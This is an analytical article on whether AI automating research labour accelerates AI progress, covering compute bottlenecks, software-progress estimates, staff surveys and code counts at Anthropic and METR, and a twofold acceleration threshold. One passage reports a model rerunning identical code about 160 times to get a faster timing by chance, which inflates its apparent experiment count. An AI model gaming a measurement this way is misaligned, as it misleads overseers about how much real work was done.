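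Such a trial could test the effect of a tenfold labour speedup by giving a team working at normal speed a tenth of its usual compute. With constant returns to scale, this team would progress a tenth as fast as one with ten times the labour and full compute, because it has a tenth of both inputs. If its progress fell to 46% of the normal pace, a tenfold labour speedup would make software progress 4.6 times as fast, matching Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. A fall to 32% would match the square-root rule, and a fall to 10% would match perfect complements. These outcomes are far enough apart for a fairly small trial to distinguish them. The six safety researchers whom Kokotajlo and Lifland polled guessed 60%, which is more optimistic than all three.

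A trial's results would depend on the size of the model each team was trying to improve. A team that could switch to a smaller model might manage well with a tenth of the compute, but this wouldn't show whether work on the largest models requires large experiments. Varying the size of the target model as well would test that directly. If the need for compute grows with the model, the same cut in compute should slow teams with larger target models more. A short trial would also exaggerate the bottleneck, because teams would have little time to develop methods that suit scarce compute.

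Cunningham and colleagues describe a related experiment that METR published in July 2026. It used NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement in training speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR then measured how much an AI agent improved the speed as spending on the agent rose. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars.

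The experiment does not measure σ, because METR varied the agent's total spending instead of changing labour while holding compute fixed. The agent's results also come from a single run. But the spending covered both inference and experiments, so a shortage of compute probably does not explain the plateau. Cunningham and colleagues think the agent had run out of easy-to-find improvements. If so, the limit was the quality of the AI labour, and more chips would not have removed it.

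## How much progress comes from software and how much from compute

The overall speedup depends on the software share, w, which Greenblatt puts at two thirds and Davidson and Houlden at one half. Calculating w from data requires the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency.

### Progress that compute does not explain

Training compute is easier to estimate than software efficiency because it follows from a model's size and the amount of training data. Nobody can observe software efficiency directly, so researchers work out how much extra training compute alone would have improved a model and count any further improvement as software progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technological progress, as the economic growth left over after accounting for extra workers and machines. The estimate of software progress also includes any errors in the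 compute estimates.

One way to measure software progress is to pick a level of capability and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Anson Ho infers from this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that software efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. The other common method fits a statistical model to the compute, capability and release dates of many AI models.

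Both methods have little data to work with. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone gives a 244-million-fold gain in efficiency a year. Statistical models avoid such results by relying on assumptions that can be wrong. Ho's earlier work assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. The estimates also provide little information about post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning model), because companies publish little about how much compute it takes.

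Many analyses start from a 2024 estimate by Ho and several colleagues that software efficiency in language models grew about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a similar figure for inference, with better algorithms cutting the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score about threefold a year. Later estimates for training have mostly been higher. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got 3.5-fold from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task can take a human before an AI system's success rate falls to half. Ho and a different group of colleagues got sixfold in 2025, and Aaron Scher's overall guess that year was twentyfold. In February 2026 Ho's own best guess was tenfold a year including post-training, though he called the evidence shoddy.

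### From growth rates to a software share

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the software share is software's part of the total:

w = ln(software factor) / [ln(software factor) + ln(compute factor)]

Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010. With 4.5-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in software, w is 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.50), or 0.42. The next table applies the formula to each estimate, with its error range in brackets. The last column gives the labour speedup that would double overall AI progress under the square-root rule.

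| Estimate | Software growth per year | Software share (w) | Labour speedup needed for P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 (1.5–64) | 0.42 (0.21–0.73) | 11 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3.5 (1.9–37) | 0.46 (0.31–0.71) | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (2–50) | 0.54 (0.32–0.72) | 8 |
| Ho at Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 (2–50) | 0.60 (0.32–0.72) | 7 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 (2–200) | 0.67 (0.32–0.78) | 6 |

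The ranges for Ho's 2026 guess and for Scher's are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. All the ranges cover only uncertainty about software, because compute growth is fixed at 4.5-fold.

Software's share of progress is one half if software and compute grow equally fast, which is near the middle of these estimates. Greenblatt's share of two thirds requires software's annual growth factor to be the square of compute's, or about 20. Davidson and Houlden use one half, but they also assume that software efficiency doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year, which would make the share 0.65.

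The estimate that software accounts for two thirds of progress is easier to defend if training compute has recently grown more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute since 2024, but they cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate and software grew tenfold a year, software's share would be 0.66. Ho also observes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

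Recent reviews give a similar spread, though they draw on many of the same studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts software growth at two- to sixfold a year and compute growth at fivefold, which gives a software share of 0.30 to 0.53. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses growth rates that give 0.45. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments might restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates of software growth from threefold to 60-fold a year, which give shares of 0.42 to 0.73 if compute grows 4.5-fold.

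In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) find a much smaller role for software in the best models. They compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the training compute of the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold. Those two factors give a software share of 0.19.

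However, the 5,000-fold rise compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B was the top scorer in the data for the first period, but OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. If compute had grown 4.5-fold a year between the releases of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, it would have risen only about 11-fold. The 7.5-fold gain in software is roughly 3.5-fold a year, in line with other estimates. It excludes methods that individual companies keep secret. The low share therefore comes mainly from the choice of models and is weak evidence that w is below 0.4.

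### Methods that help more in larger runs

In the formula for w, a better method is worth the same factor in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time to see how much it matters.

In a small language model, most improvements each reduced the compute needed for a given performance by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for other changes, such as better data, brings the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, about 290 times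 as much.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If that trend continues up to the training runs of 2023, switching from LSTMs to an early transformer multiplied efficiency by 352. Chinchilla scaling, which gave models more training data relative to their size, makes little difference in small runs but multiplied efficiency by 3.7 at the scale of 2023. The remaining improvements multiply efficiency by another 2.6 at any scale, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Counted in doublings, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this total.

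In very small training runs, the same decade of research improved algorithmic efficiency only about 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over ten years. A company that trains at the largest scale has therefore benefited far more from better algorithms than a university group that trains small models.

These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The 2023 runs used about 100,000 times as much compute as the experiment's largest LSTM runs, so a small error in the measured trend would change the totals a lot. The study also stops in 2023 and does not cover reasoning models. It supports the claim that some gains depend on scale more strongly than it supports the exact factor.

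If methods help more at larger scales, some of what researchers record as software progress comes from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that all use the same design but train with more compute each year. Their software efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not when compared with a simpler transformer.

Taking out 63% a year gives a rough idea of how much this could matter for w:

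| Apparent software growth per year | Software share (w) | Share after removing 63% a year | Labour speedup needed for P = 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 11 and 28 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 7 and 10 |

This correction is probably too large for recent years, because companies were already using transformers, but its direction is clear. The more past software progress depended on growing compute, the less overall progress can gain from faster research labour.

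Scale can also be a reason to raise the estimated growth rate of software efficiency. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecasting analysis, starts from about fourfold growth a year and suggests raising this to 6.3-fold to account for methods that help most in large runs. The two adjustments are compatible, because software efficiency may be growing faster at the largest scale than older estimates suggest while a smaller part of that growth comes from new ideas.

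### Better algorithms that need more chips

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what dependence on scale could mean for automated research:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this formula, C is the capability of an AI model (not experiment compute, as in earlier formulas), A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000. If researchers double A to 200 while T stays at 100, the smaller of the two is still 100, so C does not change. The better algorithms raise C only when the company also uses more training compute. If it doubles T to 200, C rises to 40,000.

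This is a second compute bottleneck, separate from the shortage of experiment compute. Without more training compute, the company would gain nothing from better algorithms, even if researchers could find them without running experiments and the labour exponent were 1.

The model also shows how the usual way of measuring software progress can go wrong. Suppose that years ago researchers raised A to 1,000, and they have had no new ideas since. When T doubles from 100 to 200, C doubles twice, from 10,000 to 40,000. Only the number of chips has changed, and faster researchers would have made no difference. But an analyst who expects C to grow in proportion to T would attribute one of the two doublings to software and set w at one half.

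But the problem may be smaller than past progress suggests. Growing compute may be the reason researchers found methods that work best in large runs, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to check that they worked. Automated researchers in that position might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

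Some evidence supports this reply. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, although the target stayed the same. GPT-2 is far larger than the models in Gundlach's experiments, so this result does not contradict the finding from those experiments that gains in very small runs were slow. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but he does not rule out that much better AI researchers could find them.

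One reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an online summary of an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, thought it made rapid progress from software alone unlikely. Another replied that if two changes had produced 91% of the gains, nobody could know what a third would do. Two such changes are too few to predict when another will come, but they suggest that steady software growth is a poor guide to what a burst of extra research labour would produce.

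### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress that compute doesn't explain comes from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. Ho gives the example of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, theirs would differ by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are not very different. Their training data changed much more, as companies moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text, often written by models.

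Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested how much data matters in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and compared their scores on fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, which is well below the product of the separate reductions.

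This result may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen data because they can learn so little, while large ones can make use of almost anything. Better designs may also matter most for keeping large training runs stable, a benefit that wouldn't show up in experiments with small models. Their tests also leave out post-training, the source of many recent gains.

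If better data explains much of software progress, the second compute bottleneck is less severe, because good data helps even in small runs. Greenblatt has noted that many past data improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. This still takes compute for experiments, but it doesn't require larger training runs.

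The supply of data could become a limit instead. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can only help so much. Companies can have models write new text, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

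Some gains from data also come from compute that the estimates leave out. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. As Ho notes, counting only the small model's compute makes software progress look faster than it was. This omission matters less for the best models, which usually have no better model to learn from.

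### Compute's total contribution

Compute can be the main cause of AI progress even if software accounts for most of that progress. If software's share is w, larger training runs directly contribute the remaining 1 − w. Compute also contributes to software's share, because researchers use it to run experiments. Software progress gets harder over time, so it keeps its pace only if research effort, including experiments, keeps growing.

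With Greenblatt's labour exponent (a) of 0.55, compute is responsible for 45% of software progress if research labour and experiment compute grow equally fast. With a software share of two thirds, its total contribution is

(1 − w) + w × (1 − a) = 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.45 ≈ 0.63

About 63% of AI progress comes from growth in compute and 37% from growth in research labour. With a software share of 0.42, compute's contribution would be 77%.

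In practice, compute has grown faster than staff. With the OpenAI growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use, 3.7-fold a year for compute and 2.3-fold for staff, compute's contribution is 71% rather than 63%. Applying the earlier discount for extra staff, which raises staff to the power of 0.7, brings it to 76%. Methods that depend on scale would raise it further.

### What happens if compute stops growing

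If training compute stops growing, all progress has to come from software, and the formula for overall progress reduces to P = w × S. Keeping the old pace (P = 1) requires a software speedup, S, of 1/w. If w is two thirds, S has to be 1.5, which takes a labour speedup of 1.5^(1/0.55), or about 2.1, with experiment compute fixed. At a labour speedup of 1.7, Greenblatt's August 2026 estimate of the actual value, progress would run at 89% of the pace it would have had with growing compute and no AI help.

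The less software contributes to progress, the more a company needs to speed up its research labour. It needs a 4.8-fold speedup if software's share is 0.42, and a 2.5-fold speedup if software grows tenfold a year. The second figure rises to 3.8 if growth in compute was responsible for 63% a year of the apparent gain in software, as in the comparison with LSTMs.

If experiment compute also stopped growing, a single labour speedup of 2.1 would keep overall progress at its old pace only at first. Software progress had relied on new chips for experiments every year, so labour would have to keep growing to make up for their absence. Suppose research labour and experiment compute had both been tripling annually. To keep overall progress at its old pace indefinitely, research effort would have to grow 1.5 times as fast as before, entirely through labour. Labour would then have to grow by a factor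 of 3^(1.5/0.55), or about 20, every year. Hiring could not supply that, so AI would have to do much more of the research.

In the main model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, software progress depends only on experiment compute, so no speedup in research labour could make up for a shortage of chips. If compute grows half as fast in this model, time horizons also grow half as fast.

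To test part of this model, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate that was similar in both families. This supports the assumed link between training compute and capability, but the comparison can't show whether labour could replace experiment compute, because the methods within each family stay the same.

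Under OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than if compute had kept growing at its earlier rate. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to take place after the slowdown begins.

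Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference to the result. In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker give labour an exponent of about 0.67 and find that halving compute growth would still slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%. The effect is small because they put OpenAI's staff growth at only 1.6-fold a year, far below the growth of its compute. With Greenblatt's constants and equal growth in labour and compute, halving compute growth would eventually slow AI progress by about 32%. Both calculations assume that research labour keeps growing at its earlier rate, so AI that made researchers faster each year would reduce the loss.

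## Labour speedups reported inside AI companies

AI companies can best measure their own labour speedup, but they have mostly published staff surveys and counts of code. Their figures and outside estimates range from 1.4x to 8x, partly because they measure different things.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (about 2.5x). Two months later, the reported multiple for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4x. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that this amounts to growth of about 16-fold a year, but he thinks the figures are too high. Many more people answered the second survey, so part of the rise may not be due to the models.

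The Mythos figure comes from an informal Slack poll in March 2026 that 130 people chose to answer. According to Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Restricting the question to those projects should exclude work nobody would have done by hand. But respondents had to pick from fixed options, and the example in the question, an uplift of 1.25, may have influenced their answers. Anthropic later warned that quick answers to such a question are unreliable, partly because many staff now do different kinds of work than they did when models were weaker. It expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

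In a separate survey of 18 staff, Anthropic asked whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around the model. Staff said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work and judging which ideas were promising. In one case, the model ran about 160 more experiments after optimising some code. Most reran identical code to try to get a faster timing by chance, so the number of experiments would overstate how much research it did.

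Even if staff report their own speedups accurately, the average would not equal the company's labour speedup. Suppose five engineers write code four times faster, but one colleague reviews all of it at the old speed. Each engineer can truthfully report a fourfold gain, yet the company merges code only as fast as the reviewer can read it. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. It could move engineers into reviewing, so the loss may be temporary, but a poll about people's own projects doesn't measure it.

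Greenblatt bases his much lower estimate of 1.55 on conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of the models. He puts the gain for research engineering alone at about 1.75, and thinks employees who have considered the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. He calls his estimate low-confidence. Todd reports that the AI Futures Project has a similar estimate, and he offers a rough check based on METR's time horizons. Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks about half the time, but it reached 80% reliability only on one-hour tasks, and those tasks are tidier than most research. Todd therefore expects it to automate less than half of researchers' work, which would keep their labour speedup below 2 if the rest takes as long as before. This check applies to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview is a stronger model.

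### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about both the speed and the value of their work, including how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median for speed was 3.

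AI can increase the speed of someone's work by more than it increases the work's value. Suppose an academic spends 10% of her week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, even if the website hardly matters to her research. METR had expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

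Among the questions on value, METR had expected higher answers to the one about copies, because several people have to coordinate their work, but the answers were not clearly higher. Respondents may not have distinguished between working faster and having more colleagues. If an answer of 2 means twice the staff, the earlier discount for parallel work reduces it to a labour speedup of about 1.6.

Respondents to METR's survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part, so they were not a representative group. METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two answers of 10 or more. In the two cases where it could see public results of the work, it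 was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This seems to support a large gain, but METR used a language model to estimate the salaries, and employers get most of the benefit of an employee's extra output. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about METR's earlier research on misjudged productivity, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

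### How far people misjudge their own speed

That research was a trial in early 2025 in which METR randomly decided whether 16 open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. According to Kwa's summary, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR knows of no other study that has compared estimated and measured gains for the same people on the same measure.

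How much this finding lowers the survey figures depends on how one applies it. Subtracting the 40-point gap reduces 4 to 3.6 and 2 to 1.6. But people usually overestimate in proportion to the true figure, so it makes more sense to divide by 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, which reduces 4 to 2.7 and 2 to 1.3. The trial therefore can't explain the whole difference between Anthropic's poll and Greenblatt's estimate, but a second correction could explain the rest. If the people who answered "four" were thinking mainly of the half of their work where AI helps most, and the other half had not sped up, a true gain of 2.7 on the first half would give a labour speedup of about √2.7, or 1.6, under a Cobb-Douglas function.

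The correction may also be out of date. Kwa says part of the error came from developers' inexperience with AI tools, which is not a problem at Anthropic. He adds that developers now prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could not run a similar trial.

### From eight times the code to a labour speedup

Counts of code don't rely on staff to estimate their own productivity. Anthropic reports that merged code per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024 and then rose eightfold. The company says the increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, but points out that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

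The labour speedup of 2.83 that Kwa calculated from this increase in July 2026 comes from his simplest model, in which AI speeds up coding and nothing else:

L = M^c

M is the multiple by which code output has grown, here 8, and c is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, which he puts at one half.

The simple model assumes that coding still takes half of researchers' time. Kwa also considers a CES function, in which people change how they spend their time. Its σ measures how easily code can replace a researcher's other work, such as planning experiments or talking to colleagues, and is not the σ between labour and compute. If g is how much faster people code per hour, then

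M = g × (share of time spent coding now / share before AI)

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speedup (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

With σ at 0.5, extra code is not much use without more of the other work, so people cut their coding time from 50% to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code about 23 times faster. Most of their benefit comes from the time this frees for everything else. With σ at 2, code can replace much of the other work, so people spend 83% of their time coding and need to code only 4.8 times faster to produce the same amount. The labour speedup is nearly the same in both cases because the larger gain in coding speed occurs where extra code is less valuable.

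The two effects cancel so closely partly by coincidence. For values of σ near 1, they cancel exactly when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If useful code had grown only 2.5-fold, the same model would give a labour speedup of 1.72 with σ at 0.5 and 1.45 with σ at 2, which is still a fairly narrow range.

The eightfold rise also makes a very low σ unlikely. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers could at most double their output of both, even if coding took no time. At a σ of 0.3, they would spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. Anthropic could narrow the range of σ further by publishing how its researchers now divide their time.

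The share of time that coding took before AI affects the labour speedup much more than σ does. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. Eight times as much code gives a labour speedup of 2 if the share was one third and 4.3 if it was 70%.

### What could bring Kwa's estimate below two

Kwa gets a labour speedup of 2.83 by assuming that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, such as the code that runs an expensive experiment, so he also models the two kinds separately. If each took half of coding time before AI, the eightfold increase could mean that people write routine code 23 times faster and important code 2.8 times faster, which gives a labour speedup of 2.49. He gets between 2.33 and 2.66 for the splits he considers plausible.

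AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by the central estimate leaves a 4.4-fold increase, for which Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives a labour speedup of 1.84 to 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than a factor of two of the increase in code output per person. Output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and he thinks newer models are not much wordier, so most of the later rise should reflect more functionality.

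More functionality does not always mean more research, because some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's models assume that people spend their time where it adds most to research, so they account for some low-value code, but not for people writing too much of it because they enjoy it.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agrees that a labour speedup of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. He points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. With coding at half of working time, that gives a labour speedup of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's estimate. Neither discount is extreme, so the count of code is weaker evidence for a speedup above 2 than Kwa's stable results suggest.

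Kwa's estimate could also be too low. For example, it assumes that AI doesn't speed up a researcher's other work. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone.

### The reported figures as overall speedups

The next table converts these figures into speedups in software progress and in overall AI progress. It uses Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 and a software share of two thirds. The last column instead uses an exponent of 0.25, which is roughly what Anthropic's statement about its threshold implies.

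| Figure | Labour speedup (L) | Software speedup (S) | Overall speedup (P) | P with an exponent of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| METR survey, highest median for value; Anthropic's median for Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
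| Kwa, all code equally useful | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Anthropic's poll for Mythos Preview | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.28 |

The survey rows use the respondents' answers without adjustment, as if they were labour speedups for a whole company. METR's respondents mostly described their own work, and many were academics, so METR's rows show what an AI company would gain if its staff benefited as much as the respondents reported.

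In a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that coding models gave "maybe" a 15–20% total speedup, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant overall progress, the labour speedup was about 1.45 to 1.6 times, in line with Greenblatt's estimate. If he meant labour, overall progress was only 5–7% faster. Either way, his figure was far below what a plain reading of the staff surveys would suggest, though he gave it before the poll about Mythos Preview.

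### The dispute over the twofold threshold

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic wants it to trigger early in the feedback loop of AI improving AI, before progress becomes extremely fast. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring more people or buying more chips.

The labour speedup required for a doubling is 3.5 according to Kwa, who counts only software progress, 5.3 according to Greenblatt, and 40 according to Anthropic's statement. These figures differ even more when expressed as code. If AI sped up only coding, and coding took half of working time before AI, staff would have to merge about 12 times as much code to reach 3.5, 28 times as much to reach 5.3, and 1,600 times as much to reach 40. So if Anthropic's 40 refers to a labour speedup, it describes a company where AI also does most of the planning, analysis and judgement.

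Company accounts and interviews with researchers support a requirement between these positions. Most imply a labour exponent of about 0.4, which gives a requirement of about 10 when the software share is two thirds. An exponent as low as 0.25 fits only the broadest definition of OpenAI's experiment compute. Anthropic has private data on its own teams but has not published the elasticity it used.

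If the requirement is high, the threshold may give little early warning. Kwa points out that even with Greenblatt's less demanding exponent, Anthropic would not reach the threshold of 2 until AI had automated more than 90% of coding.

### Anthropic's evidence that AI had not doubled its pace

Anthropic measured an acceleration in AI capabilities around Mythos Preview using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones. If the trend is split at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is split at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The estimate depends too much on where the trend is split to establish a new rate, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview accurately.

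Anthropic argues that AI did not cause the jump. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said the models available at the time had not helped significantly. These interviews are its most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because the details are secret. Staff also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. When Anthropic followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified.

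Anthropic also argues that the jump came from work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any acceleration caused by AI would have come from earlier models. Greenblatt thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large speedup, a stronger one should cause an even larger one.

Mythos Preview made about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months, and a bigger training run might explain most of that jump. The model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, from which Todd infers that it is about five times larger. If its training compute was also five times larger, that is slightly more than a year's increase at the usual growth of 4.5-fold a year. If compute accounts for a third of AI progress, the larger run alone would account for about 4.3 months of overall progress. Two months of ordinary software progress would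 add another 1.3, for a total of 5.6 months. That would leave almost none of the jump to attribute to AI help, but Anthropic has not published the model's training compute.

### What a speedup would look like in the ECI

In Epoch AI's version of the index, which covers all companies, the best available model's score rose by 14 to 16 points a year from late 2024 to September 2026. If every point represents the same amount of progress, and the pace without AI help is 15 points a year, an overall speedup of 1.2 times would raise that pace to 18 points a year. A speedup of 1.75 times would raise it to about 26, and a doubling to 30.

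If the ECI had risen by 26 or 30 points a year for two years, the change would have been easy to see, but nobody claims that AI was helping that much in 2024. Greenblatt estimates that the labour speedup was about 1.3 with Opus 4.5 and 1.55 with Mythos Preview, which raised the overall speedup from about 1.1 to 1.18. Averaged over the whole period, the overall speedup would have added perhaps one or two points a year, no more than the spread between estimates of the trend. The ECI is therefore compatible with his figures, but it would look much the same if AI had not helped at all.

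It is also weak evidence against 1.75 if that speedup began only in April 2026. With the speedup, the best score would have risen by about 11 points instead of 6 over the five months to September. But a company has to test new methods, train a model with them and check it for safety before release. If this takes three months, only two months of faster progress would show by September, adding about 2 points, which a single strong or weak release could hide.

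Changes in training compute also make the test harder. One unusually large training run can look like faster research, and slower growth in compute can hide a real gain. If training compute stopped growing and the trend didn't change, software progress would have sped up. Ideas also get harder to find, so some of the help from AI may go into keeping the trend steady, and the slope alone can't show how much progress would have slowed without that help.

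The models Anthropic released after Mythos Preview did not continue the jump. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the company's earlier trend, though there was little time to use Mythos Preview in developing it. In May, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the company's frontier. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was on the expected trend at automating AI research and still well below the company's human engineers, and METR's testing was consistent with this. Claude Opus 5, released in July, was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the most capable model then on general release, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

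Several of these models were not meant to be Anthropic's strongest, so their scores are a poor measure of how fast its research was progressing. Mythos 5 is a better test, but a speedup of 1.2 would add less than a point over the two months after Mythos Preview. In September 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. That rules out the top of the range, but none of the overall speedups in the table above, which are all below 2.

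## Models in which faster progress speeds up research again

The formulas that turn a labour speedup into an overall speedup describe a single moment. Over time, faster software progress produces better models, which do more of the research and speed up research labour again. Meanwhile, each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether the first speedup grows or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

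Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when software progress keeps getting faster with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. They avoid the better-known term "recursive self-improvement" because people mean different things by it. According to METR, some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, while others, including the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

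### The return to research

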